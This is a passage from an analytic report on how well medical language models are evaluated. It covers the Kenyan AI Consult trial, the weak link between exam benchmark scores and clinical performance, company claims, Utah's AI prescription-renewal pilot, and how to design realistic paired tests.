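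Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Failure was slightly more common in the AI group before adjustment and less likely after it, but neither result shows a clear effect.

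The uneven spread of patients across clinics may explain why the benefit appears only after adjustment. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at the clinics that supplied most of the AI group, the raw percentages would understate any benefit. Adjusting for the clinic is sensible, but a benefit that depends on the adjustment needs confirmation. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, so a small benefit is still possible but a large one is unlikely.

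As in the earlier study, physicians rated the notes from the AI group more highly. The odds that they considered the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high as in the control group, with a similar figure for the treatment plan. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in the correct use of antibiotics for fever, the treatment of newly diagnosed high blood pressure or the diagnosis of malnutrition in children. Part of the improvement in ratings may therefore have come from better-written notes. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model.

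Clinicians also often disregard good advice, at least in part. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's red warnings and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

The control group may also have benefited indirectly from AI Consult. The trial began in the same network of clinics four days after the earlier study ended. In that study, clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid some mistakes before any warning appeared. If some of them joined the control group, their better habits would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

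Some benefits would not show up within 14 days. Michigan Public (2026) describes Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard an unusual whoosh in an infant's chest. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch a problem she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent the child home, the trial might well have recorded no treatment failure. A single case cannot show how often this happens. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

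In written tests, models had scored far higher than Kenyan clinicians. Mwaniki and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the trial's, gave five models and 51 Kenyan medical graduates 507 cases written by local nurses. Family physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. For agreement with medical guidelines, the models' average scores ranged from 4.25 to 4.72, while the clinicians averaged 2.86. The set-up favored the models somewhat, because the clinicians wrote their answers by hand and more than half had less than a year's experience.

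That large lead is compatible with the trial's small or absent effect on patients. The written test compared a model's answer with a clinician's, whereas AI Consult only advises the clinician, who still makes the decision. Treatment succeeded for about 98% of the control patients, so even perfect advice could have changed the outcome for very few of them.

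## What exam scores predict and which claims they support

In Kenya, language models scored far above clinicians on written cases, yet giving clinicians a model had no clear effect on their patients. Those results come from one country and a few models. Other researchers have pooled hundreds of studies to see how well test scores predict clinical performance in general, but many of their measures of clinical performance are written tests.

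### Knowledge tests and practice tests

Gong and colleagues reviewed 39 medical benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) published between 2017 and August 2025. They classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and 3 as a mixture. They report that leading models scored 84% to 90% on the knowledge tests and 45% to 69% on the practice tests. They conclude that exam scores are "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness".

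The two groups of tests contain different problems, so this difference does not measure the format gap. The lowest practice score, 45.8%, comes from DiagnosisArena, a set of 1,113 difficult cases from leading medical journals. Practising doctors averaged 20% on them. The model scored more than twice as high as the doctors, so its score is not evidence of a weakness in clinical practice. The cases would probably be hard in exam form too.

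The practice scores also measure different things. The 69.7% on MedAgentBench is the share of 300 tasks that a model completed in a simulated record system. The 60% on HealthBench is the share of rubric points earned, not the share of correct replies. The scores on MedAgentBench, HealthBench and DiagnosisArena come from three different models. The sorting of the tests is also debatable, since the practice group includes the Swedish medical licensing exam and a set of USMLE-style questions.

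The size of the gap between knowledge and practice scores depends on which figures are compared. Gong and colleagues report a gap of 39 to 45 points, which is the knowledge range minus the lowest practice score. Subtracting the highest practice score instead gives 15 to 21 points. In their list of individual results, the best models score about 70% to 79% on multiple-choice exams, which is below the knowledge range. MedAgentBench's 69.7% would hardly be a drop from those scores.

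The review's most alarming figure, a safety score of only 40% to 50%, comes from a single benchmark. Elsewhere the review reports an average of 54.7% for six models on that benchmark and 91.2% for the best one. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of comparisons between benchmarks as low. Their conclusion about exam scores may still be right, but it needs other evidence.

Only three of the knowledge tests include questions for which "insufficient information" is an acceptable answer. A model can get full marks on the others without recognizing when a case cannot be settled yet.

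### How many studies use real patient data

The often-quoted figure that only 5% of evaluations used real patient data comes from a review of 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. (Gong and colleagues give the number of studies as 761.) Nearly half of the 519 tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing exam questions.

That figure is out of date. In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (2026), Chen, Alyakin and colleagues used a language model to help sort 4,609 studies published up to September 2025.

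| Type of study | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |

Two reviews of single specialties found that a similar or higher share of studies used real patient data. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* reported 24% of 187 studies, and *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* reported 32% of 31. Part of the rise from 5% may come from different definitions of real data, but most of it is probably genuine, because three reviews reported figures above 20%.

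Real data alone does not make a study strong. Only 19 of the 1,048 studies that used real data were prospective randomized trials. At least a quarter of all the studies Chen and colleagues found had samples smaller than 30. With 30 cases, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Models beat humans in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons, and the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the humans had. A headline that AI "outperforms doctors" therefore means little without those two details.

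### What a correlation of 0.59 allows

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, tested whether exam scores predict clinical results. They collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 studies. Each study had compared at least three models, so they could check whether the models ranked in the same order as on MedQA. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation for MedQA was 0.59, the highest of the 15 benchmarks they tried.

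A second measure in the study, Kendall's τ, is easier to interpret. It is the share of pairs of models that two tests rank the same way, minus the share that they rank in opposite ways. If there are no ties, the share of pairs ranked the same way is therefore

(1 + τ) / 2.

For MedQA, τ was 0.52, so the model with the higher exam score also did better on the clinical task in about 76% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figures vary widely by type of task.

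| Clinical task | Number of tasks | Rank correlation with MedQA | Pairs ranked the same way (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 5 | 0.80 | 87% |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 | 82% |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 | 81% |
| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 | 72% |
| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 | 73% |
| Extracting information from text | 13 | 0.28 | 60% |

These estimates are rough because the studies compared only 3.6 models per task on average. With three models, a rank correlation without ties can take only four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1). Kim and Yoon also estimated about 42% of the medical benchmark scores because nobody had published them.

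The label "real-world clinical performance" overstates how realistic the tests were. Two-thirds of the clinical results came from multiple-choice tests, and more than three-quarters used vignettes, quizzes or board exam questions. Scores on MedQA, which is itself an exam, correlated most strongly with results on board exam questions, at 0.76. The correlation with results on clinical vignettes was 0.54. It might be lower still for unedited notes or conversations with patients, which few of the studies used.

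The correlation is also weak evidence about medical knowledge in particular. Scores on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, predicted the clinical results almost as well as MedQA scores did, with a correlation of 0.54. HumanEval, a programming test, had a correlation of 0.52. This is probably because larger and better-trained models do better at nearly everything, and MedQA is one of many ways to identify them.

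A rank correlation also does not measure how high the scores are. If three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on an exam and 50%, 40% and 30% in a clinic, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every model scores 40 points lower in the clinic. Kim and Yoon's result is therefore compatible with a large format gap or with none.

A hospital could reasonably use such a correlation to prefer a model of GPT-4's class over a small one from 2023 for questions about diagnosis, but not to choose between two current flagship models. The 85 models ranged from very weak to GPT-4o, and a correlation across a wide range usually shrinks when the candidates have similar scores, as the leading models now do on MedQA. The correlation also does not predict how well people will do with a model's help. In the Oxford trial, MedQA scores on matched questions were largely uncorrelated with users' results.

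### Exam questions matched to patients' notes

Construct validity is a concept from psychological testing. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) applies psychologists' methods to medical AI, using a depression questionnaire as its main example. To validate the questionnaire, researchers compare its scores with psychiatrists' diagnoses and check that its questions cover all the main symptoms and that its scores don't simply track some other trait. In the modern view, validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test, so a licensing exam may be valid evidence that a graduate is ready for supervised practice but poor evidence that a chatbot is.

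Findings on how doctors' licensing scores relate to their later careers cannot be assumed to apply to language models. A human candidate who knows the treatment for a heart attack has usually also spent years on hospital wards, talked to patients and learned to read a chart. The exam does not test all of these skills, and a language model may have the knowledge without them. Some of the Llama 2 models that had matched ChatGPT on medical exams could not reliably tell a low laboratory result from a normal one.

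Alaa and colleagues tried to validate MedQA with records from a large academic hospital. For each question, they found ten notes in which a doctor had recorded the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, in the assessment and plan. They tested models on both the questions and the notes. To measure predictive value, they calculated α, a model's accuracy on the notes whose matching question it had answered correctly.

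They report that α was only slightly higher than the model's accuracy on all the notes, and conclude that a correct exam answer does not strongly predict success with real cases. But the accuracy on all the notes already includes the notes behind α. A fairer comparison is with β, the accuracy on notes whose matching question the model got wrong. The paper does not give β, but its other figures imply it. If *m* is the model's MedQA score and every question has the same number of notes, then

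accuracy on all notes = *m*α + (1 − *m*)β.

For PMY MedLlama, a model adapted for medicine, this is 0.36 = 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × β, which makes β about 0.09.

| Model | MedQA | All matched notes | Notes for questions it got right (α) | Notes for questions it got wrong (β, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
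| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |

For three of these four models, a correct exam answer predicted success on the matching notes, quite strongly for the two medical models. The exam is therefore more informative about which topics a model can handle than Alaa and colleagues suggest. But a model that has mastered a topic in the exam still fails on about half of the related notes.

The exam was much worse at ranking the models. PMY MedLlama had the highest MedQA score of the seven models with published results, but Llama 3, which came second to last on the exam, was the most accurate on the notes. GPT-4's result is hard to interpret because the model often gave no answer to the notes. Its 71% on MedQA is also far below the 86.1% that others have reported, so the set-up may not have suited it. Seven models are also too few for firm conclusions about rankings.

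Two features of the experiment probably lowered the scores on the notes. The notes came without answer options, so the experiment changed the answer format as well as the input. The matching was also loose, as Alaa and colleagues acknowledge. A note may list a dozen problems and mention the drug in passing. A doctor who read it might reasonably name something else, but no doctors took the test.

The same team found that MedQA contained proportionally more questions about diagnosis and fewer about treatment than the hospital's notes did, and that its vignettes contained far fewer medical concepts. Both differences limit what a MedQA score can represent, though neither shows that a model will fail on notes.

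Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of Alaa's co-authors, goes further. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* summarizes an *NEJM AI* article in which she and others argue that exam benchmarks distract the field. Exams do not test tasks such as summarizing a conversation or writing a prescription, and leave out what nurses and other staff know. Raji told the magazine that optimism about these systems had been "anchored to these medical exam test benchmarks" and was now leading hospitals to deploy them. Kim and Yoon's results support her point about tasks, since MedQA scores predicted performance on treatment and diagnosis far better than on information extraction, the skill a record-summarizing tool needs most.

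The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 papers from leading AI conferences, warns that weak links between a test's tasks and the ability it is meant to measure can lead to unsupported claims and bad policy.

### Four steps from an exam score to a patient's health

A claim that a model will help patients because it passed an exam depends on four inferences, and each needs its own evidence.

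| Inference | Evidence needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| From exam score to medical knowledge | Scores on unpublished questions and on questions without options | The model uses cues in the options or remembers the question |
| From knowledge to correct answers on real inputs | Tests on real notes, messages and conversations, with doctors for comparison | The key fact is missing, hard to find or never asked for |
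| From correct answers to better decisions | Randomized trials of people with and without the model | The user ignores good advice or follows bad advice |
| From better decisions to better health | Trials that follow patients | The patient would have recovered anyway or cannot get the recommended care |

For the leading models, the inference from exam scores to medical knowledge is now the safest of the four. These models scored 98% and 99% on German exam questions with restricted access, which contamination cannot easily explain. How well exam scores support claims about real inputs depends on whether those inputs are doctors' notes or patients' own accounts.

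There is less evidence about clinicians' decisions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of clinicians who worked with a model and called the evidence "highly uncertain and context-dependent". They recommend trials that take place in ordinary clinics and prioritize errors and safety. There is even less evidence about patients' health, and the largest trial so far, at Penda's clinics in Kenya, did not establish a benefit.

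A weak result at one step can undo a strong result at an earlier one. In the Oxford trial, the models named conditions very well on their own but the people using them did not, and models with better exam scores could not have made up most of the difference.

Strong evidence at a later step can also make the earlier steps unnecessary. If a large trial showed that patients recover faster when a clinic uses a certain model, nobody would need to know the model's MedQA score. PreA, the chatbot that shortened visits in a trial at two Chinese hospitals, ran on a small, cheap model. The trial is the evidence that it saves time, and the model's exam results don't strengthen that evidence.

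Such evidence applies only to the use the researchers tested. A trial of a chatbot that takes patient histories before a visit does not support using the same chatbot to decide who needs an ambulance. An exam score seems to apply to medicine in general only because it leaves the other three inferences untested.

### The case for keeping exams as a screen

Alaa and colleagues criticize medical benchmarks but do not want to abolish them. Public benchmarks are quick to run, and other researchers can reproduce the results. A hospital trial takes months or years and needs the hospital's cooperation, which most researchers cannot get. They also point out that simulated patients and other more realistic tests are constructed too, and need validation as much as MedQA does.

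A low exam score is more informative than a high one. A model that has not learned that giant cell arteritis requires a steroid cannot recommend one unless it can look the treatment up, however well it questions the patient. Failing the exam is therefore a good reason not to use a model for questions about diagnosis and treatment, but a model that passes still needs further testing.

The exam no longer screens out any flagship model, because they all pass. It is still useful for screening the small models that hospitals run on their own computers for privacy reasons, whose scores vary widely. Developers can also use it to check that an update or extra training has not damaged a model's existing knowledge.

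An exam used as a screen can also reject good tools. A small model that finds allergies in old notes may not need to know how to treat a rare kidney disease, and Kim and Yoon's correlation of 0.28 for information extraction suggests that MedQA would be a poor way to choose such a model. A few hundred notes in which a pharmacist has marked every allergy would make a better screen.

The main risk is that buyers and users will treat a passing score as proof of competence. Exam scores are easy to quote and compare, and people associate these exams with qualified doctors, so the public reads much more into "passed the medical licensing exam" than an examiner would.

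### Claims by companies

In the summer of 2025, OpenEvidence, whose search tool many US doctors use, announced that it had built the first AI to score 100% on the USMLE. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski asks how people would have reacted if the tool had done badly. They might have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative of real medicine, or seen the result as a weakness the company needed to fix. A company has good reason to advertise a perfect score only if it would have taken a bad one seriously.

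A perfect score supports the claim that the system can answer this kind of exam question. It does not show that the system never gets one wrong, since 300 correct answers out of 300 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1%. It also does not show that the product is the best available. In the *Nature Medicine* comparison, OpenEvidence scored 89.6% on MedQA questions, below all three general models. The announcement and the comparison used different questions, and the product may have changed in between, but a buyer who relied on the announced 100% would have expected a better result.

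Vera Health evaluates its own, similar tool in *Comprehensive Performance Evaluation of Vera* (2025), which describes the product as "an advanced clinical decision-support system" that delivers "reliable, contextually-appropriate answers". The evidence is three sets of medical knowledge questions, one of them based on the USMLE. Those tests are relevant to the first inference, from exam score to knowledge. But "decision support" is a claim about the third inference, because it implies that doctors decide better with the tool than without it. To support that claim, the company would need a trial like the one that compared doctors with and without GPT-4.

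Doctronic, a US start-up with a medical chatbot, relies on evidence from patient consultations instead of exams. In its application to the state of Utah, the company calls its product "the world's best artificial intelligence health assistant". It cites a study of 500 urgent care consultations by video or chat, in which the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Deseret News (2026) reported the second figure as a 99% match with physicians' treatment plans.

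Real consultations are better evidence than exam questions, but an AI can agree with a clinician and still be wrong. The diagnoses differed in about 95 of the 500 cases, while the plans differed in only 4, so in at least 91 cases the AI and the clinician disagreed about the illness but were counted as agreeing on what to do. That is plausible for coughs and colds, where rest and fluids suit many diagnoses, but it also suggests that the study defined a match generously. Experts who reviewed the cases with different diagnoses preferred the AI's performance in 36.1% of them. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study.

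### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic used this study to apply for permission to renew prescriptions with AI. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls the resulting program the first state-approved one in the US that lets an AI system "legally participate in medical decision-making" for renewals. The system can extend an existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

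The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and passes the case to a clinician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks patients what the drug is for, whether it works, whether they have side effects and what else they take. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the system or against clinicians who are merely named as the prescriber. Patients who are harmed can still sue the company.

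The study of urgent care has little bearing on prescription renewals. A clinician who renews a blood pressure drug rarely has to make a new diagnosis, but does have to notice if the patient has become pregnant, if a kidney test is overdue, or if the pills may be causing the dizziness the patient mentions. Neither agreement on sore throat diagnoses nor an exam score tests the ability to notice these things.

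The agreement does provide for better evidence, because Doctronic must report every month how many requests the system accepted and denied and how often reviewing physicians agreed with those decisions. Agreement rates can still mislead when most requests are harmless. If doctors would refuse 3 requests in 100, a system that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time and miss every dangerous case. The state therefore needs to know how often the system refuses a request when a doctor would.

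For at least its first three months, the pilot was in the first of three phases, in which a licensed practitioner authorizes every request, according to an update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the cases in which its system and clinicians disagreed as posing "minor-to-moderate" risk at most. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found possible vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The absence of reported serious incidents mostly reflects how the system performs with clinician review, so it cannot show what will happen without that review.

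Doctors on Utah's medical licensing board objected to the program in a letter (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, a law firm's summary, reports that the board strongly recommended suspending it. Eleven of the 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory* (2026), which the state sent the next day.

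The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the system should have access to the patient's health record. Without the record, the system has only what the patient reports, what the bottle shows and the prescription network's data. The memorandum compares this with the information clinicians across the US routinely have when they renew prescriptions. That is a sensible baseline, because a doctor who approves renewals between appointments may not open the full record either. But a doctor who has treated the patient for years may remember a problem the patient would not think to mention.

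Utah has since gone beyond renewals. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla Health's AI may write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. By October, two more companies, Legion and August AI, had joined the program with their own pilots. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had also signed on. A first prescription needs stronger evidence than a renewal because no clinician has yet decided that the patient has the disease and can take the drug.

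### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, the rules for medical software depend mainly on what its maker says it is for. In the US, software meant to diagnose or treat disease is legally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees it. Congress exempted some tools for health professionals in 2016, if the professionals can review the basis for a recommendation themselves. The EU requires a clinical evaluation of a device for its stated purpose, and an independent body must check most software that informs diagnosis or treatment before it goes on sale. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency also expects clinical evidence for the stated purpose.

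None of the three accepts passing a licensing exam as sufficient. A company could include exam results in its application as evidence of medical knowledge, but it would still have to show that the product works for its intended patients and users. A regulator would ask how a renewal tool decides on renewals, not how it scores on questions about rare diseases.

Many language models never undergo this test. A company can keep a general chatbot outside the medical device rules by saying that the chatbot does not diagnose or treat disease, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. Gong and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,016 FDA-authorized AI devices, none of which used a large language model as of 2024.

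The Utah program shows how much the evidence required of a medical AI depends on enforcement. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. But Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene. For now, Doctronic has to produce only the evidence that its agreement with the state requires.

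## How to build tests from realistic inputs

A good test of Doctronic's renewal system would consist of renewal requests, with enough of the kind a doctor would refuse. A test of a tool that advises nurses would use the questions nurses bring to doctors. After settling a test's purpose, its developers have to choose the patients, decide how much to tidy each record and agree on the right answers. Most choices that make a test more realistic also make it harder to mark or more expensive.

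### Starting from the tasks and patients of the setting

MedHELM, a collection of medical tests from Stanford, Microsoft and other partners, began with a list of 98 tasks that people do in health care, from suggesting a diagnosis to assigning billing codes (*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, 2026). Twenty-nine clinicians from 14 specialties reviewed the list, and their comments helped expand it to 121 tasks in 22 groups. The team then matched existing tests to the groups and added 13 new tests, 12 of them built from health records.

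The nine models in the study averaged between 0.74 and 0.85 on writing clinical notes and between 0.53 and 0.63 on administration. These figures do not establish that administration is harder for models, because other language models graded the notes on a scale, while the administrative tests required a matching answer or billing code. Fifteen of the 22 groups also contain only one test. MedHELM is more useful to a hospital comparing models on a particular task. Its developers released version 0.8.0 of the software in September 2026 and want to make it easier for hospitals to add private datasets.

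Mwaniki and colleagues drew 507 cases from a pool of 7,606 that 145 nurses in three Kenyan counties had written about the problems they see. Local nurses know which drugs a rural clinic stocks, and they write the kind of English a model would receive there. But the cases are still vignettes, because a nurse has already selected the facts. Doctors also removed cases they considered incomplete, although a nurse asking for advice may well leave something out. The cases were all in English, and the paper cites a study from Rwanda in which models' ratings fell by 0.2 to 0.3 points out of 5 when the cases were in Kinyarwanda.

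### Choosing the cases

Teaching cases have a clear answer and a lesson. Consecutive cases include every eligible patient who arrives in a given period, so they keep the usual mix of minor, unclear and serious problems. But they contain few dangerous conditions. If 1 patient in 100 has a disease that doctors must not miss, 500 consecutive patients will include only about five with it.

Many developers therefore balance their samples. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can audit hospital records from MIMIC-IV, for example to determine whether a patient's kidneys were injured after a CT scan. It has 25 such questions, each with 30 patients chosen to give a mix of likely "yes", "no" and unresolvable cases. The Kenyan team took at most 46 cases from each of 12 areas of nursing, so newborn care counted as much as adult health.

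An average over a balanced sample does not estimate how a model would perform in a clinic. Suppose a model is right in 90% of ordinary cases and 60% of emergencies. Its average accuracy would be 75% on a sample split evenly between the two, but 89.4% in a clinic where 2% of patients are emergencies (0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 60%). Neither average shows the 40% error rate in emergencies. A sensible compromise is to take consecutive patients, add extra emergencies, and report accuracy for ordinary cases and emergencies separately before weighting each by how common it is in the clinic.

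### Keeping the record as it was

Chatrath and colleagues kept laboratory results, drug orders and free-text notes separate, as they were in the original records, so the agent has to find the relevant ones and reconcile them. An agent could fail because it cannot query a database, as some of the Llama 2 models did when they tried to use tools that did not exist. The team therefore provided search tools that clinicians had checked, organized by categories such as medications and imaging.

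Schwethelm and colleagues had language models sort most of each discharge summary into tables, so that an agent can request one finding, such as the examination of the abdomen, without receiving the whole page. Doctors checked a sample and found that 92.2% to 99.8% of the items were correct, depending on the section. The tables therefore introduce a few errors, and they also spare the agent the work of finding one line in a long note.

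The tables do make it easier to hide facts that staff recorded after the decision. Schwethelm and colleagues labeled each examination finding by when it was made, so they could remove findings from the day of discharge, when the doctors already knew the diagnosis.

In the invented case of the woman with headache and jaw pain, a test of Saturday's decision would have to hide Sunday's loss of sight and the ESR result, which arrived after she had gone home. The right answer would also change, because nobody could have been sure of giant cell arteritis on Saturday. A fair key would give a model credit for suspecting it, examining the scalp and making sure somebody followed up the blood test.

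Strictly hiding later information from the model requires exact times, which records often lack. A scan is ordered, performed and reported at different times, and de-identifying MIMIC-IV removed explicit dates from the notes. Developers have to discard cases when they cannot reconstruct the sequence of events, which again skews the test toward tidy records.

### Letting the model ask

Requiring a model to request information can show whether it can identify what is relevant. But when the test uses stored records, the model can obtain only what a doctor once ordered. To reduce the number of requests the records couldn't answer, Schwethelm and colleagues selected patients whose records contained enough evidence, such as a heart tracing for a suspected heart attack. This makes the cases solvable but excludes patients whose doctors never thought of the test. A simulated patient can answer more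 questions, but there are doubts about how realistic it is.

Logging the requests lets researchers check how a model reached its answer. In CliniCARE-Bench, the 16 systems reached the right verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. Their scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 points when Chatrath and colleagues withheld credit from answers that relied on a forbidden shortcut, such as inferring a complication from a billing code alone. The stricter score also changed the ranking, but it depends on clinicians' rules about acceptable methods, and a good investigator may use a method the clinicians did not foresee.

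An interactive test also needs a version that gives the model full information about the same patients, as Hager and colleagues' does. Comparing the two helps separate errors caused by asking poor questions from errors in reasoning about the answers.

### Setting the answer when doctors disagree

Some real cases have no single right answer, and removing them would make the test easier. CliniCARE-Bench keeps them by allowing two verdicts besides "yes" and "no". One means the record lacks necessary data, and the other means the data are there but doctors could reasonably interpret them differently.

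When a test asks whether a patient developed kidney injury after a CT scan, the answer is "yes" if creatinine, a waste product in the blood, rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL or to 1.5 times its earlier level within 48 hours. If the record has only one reading from that time and it is normal, the data are insufficient because creatinine may have peaked later. For a patient on long-term dialysis, the thresholds do not apply, so the case is ambiguous. All 16 systems gave definite answers to unresolvable cases more often than they declined to answer resolvable ones.

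Even with such detailed rules, two clinicians who reviewed the same 25 cases agreed on only 80% of the verdicts. A score above 80% may partly reflect how closely a model follows one doctor's habits. Reporting how often the doctors agreed helps readers interpret a score of, say, 76%.

Chatrath and colleagues had three AI systems apply the rules to all 750 cases and used the majority verdict as the reference answer. The systems agreed on 556 cases, split two to one on 183 and gave three different verdicts on 11, which went to clinicians. Clinicians also checked a sample of the other verdicts and accepted all 46 unanimous ones but only 18 of 24 majority ones. If the same rate holds for all 183 split cases, about 46 reference answers are wrong, or 6% of the test. Sending every split case to a clinician would have fixed most of these errors, but it would have raised the number of cases sent from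 11 to 194. The clinicians read the AI systems' reports instead of the records, so they could not notice evidence that all three systems had missed.

### Experts, rubrics and models as graders

Expert graders can recognize a good answer that nobody anticipated, but they are slow and often disagree. In the Kenyan study, six family physicians completed about 6,000 readings in less than four weeks, and one model's answers had a median length of 1,015 words. Agreement between pairs of physicians, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.55. Kappa can be low even when graders mostly agree if nearly every answer gets a high score, as the models' answers did, but agreement on the doctors' answers was often weak too.

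A rubric makes grading more consistent, but it fixes each item's value in advance, which is why the two replies in the invented HealthBench example tied.

Model graders cost the least. MedHELM uses a jury of three models to grade written answers. On 56 answers, the jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians. MedHELM concludes that the jury can stand in for clinicians, but the evidence is limited. The paper's preprint, *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.69 for the jury's agreement with clinicians. On the 31 clinical notes in the sample, the jury agreed with clinicians less (0.31) than the clinicians agreed with each other (0.46).

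A model used as a grader may also score its own answers too highly. GPT-5.5 graded the investigations in CliniCARE-Bench, helped set the reference verdicts and was one of the systems tested. It is safer to use graders from several companies and have doctors mark a random sample without knowing the source. Evaluators comparing formats should also hide from graders whether an answer came from the exam form or the raw form, since a grader that scores one form more harshly would create a gap by itself.

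### Giving doctors the same work

A doctor's score on the same cases shows how hard they are only if the doctor and the model have the same task as well as the same text. In the Kenyan study, doctors wrote as if advising a nurse, who would already know the basics, while the models were told to answer as a professor of primary health care. The doctors' answers had a median length of 100 words, and the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. Unsurprisingly, the doctors' worst rating was for leaving out important information. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks were not equivalent and that length may have revealed the source of each answer to the graders.

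To compare doctors and software fairly, researchers can give both the same word limit and reference works, and use an ordering system that suits both. The doctors should also be those who would otherwise do the work. Each of these conditions takes the test a little further from normal practice, where doctors have colleagues to ask and can look at the patient.

### A paired test with 469 cases

A test can combine these choices to measure the format gap directly. Suppose a hospital gives a model the cases of consecutive emergency patients, each in two forms. The raw form is the record as it stood when the decision was made. For the exam form, a doctor rewrites the same facts as a vignette without adding anything. Both forms end with the same free-response question, so answer options cannot explain a difference in results. The model answers each form in a separate session.

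Most cases will be right in both forms or wrong in both, and these contribute nothing to the difference. The information comes from cases that the model gets right in one form only. Let *d* be the share of such cases and *δ* the true drop in accuracy from exam form to raw form. The usual formula for the number of cases, which R. J. Connor published in 1987 and *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* reproduces, is

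*n* = (*z*₁√*d* + *z*₂√(*d* − *δ*²))² / *δ*².

The value of *z*₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, so a study would find a significant difference 5% of the time if no true difference existed. The value of *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, so a study would detect the true drop 80% of the time.

If 15% of cases are right in one form only and the true drop is 5 points, then *d* = 0.15 and *δ* = 0.05, so

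*n* = (0.759 + 0.323)² / 0.0025 ≈ 469.

Typically, the model would get 47 cases right only in exam form and 23 right only in raw form. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, compares those two numbers. The estimated drop in accuracy from exam to raw form would be 5.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 8.6. The study would therefore show that accuracy drops, but would not measure the size of the drop precisely.

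Using different patients for the two forms would take far more cases than the paired design. With accuracies of 90% and 85%, each group would need 686 patients, or 1,372 in total. The number of patients the paired design needs depends heavily on both assumptions.

| True drop | 10% right in one form only | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,960 | 2,941 | 4,904 |
| 5 points | 312 | 469 | 783 |
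| 10 points | Cannot be this large unless every change is a loss | 116 | 194 |

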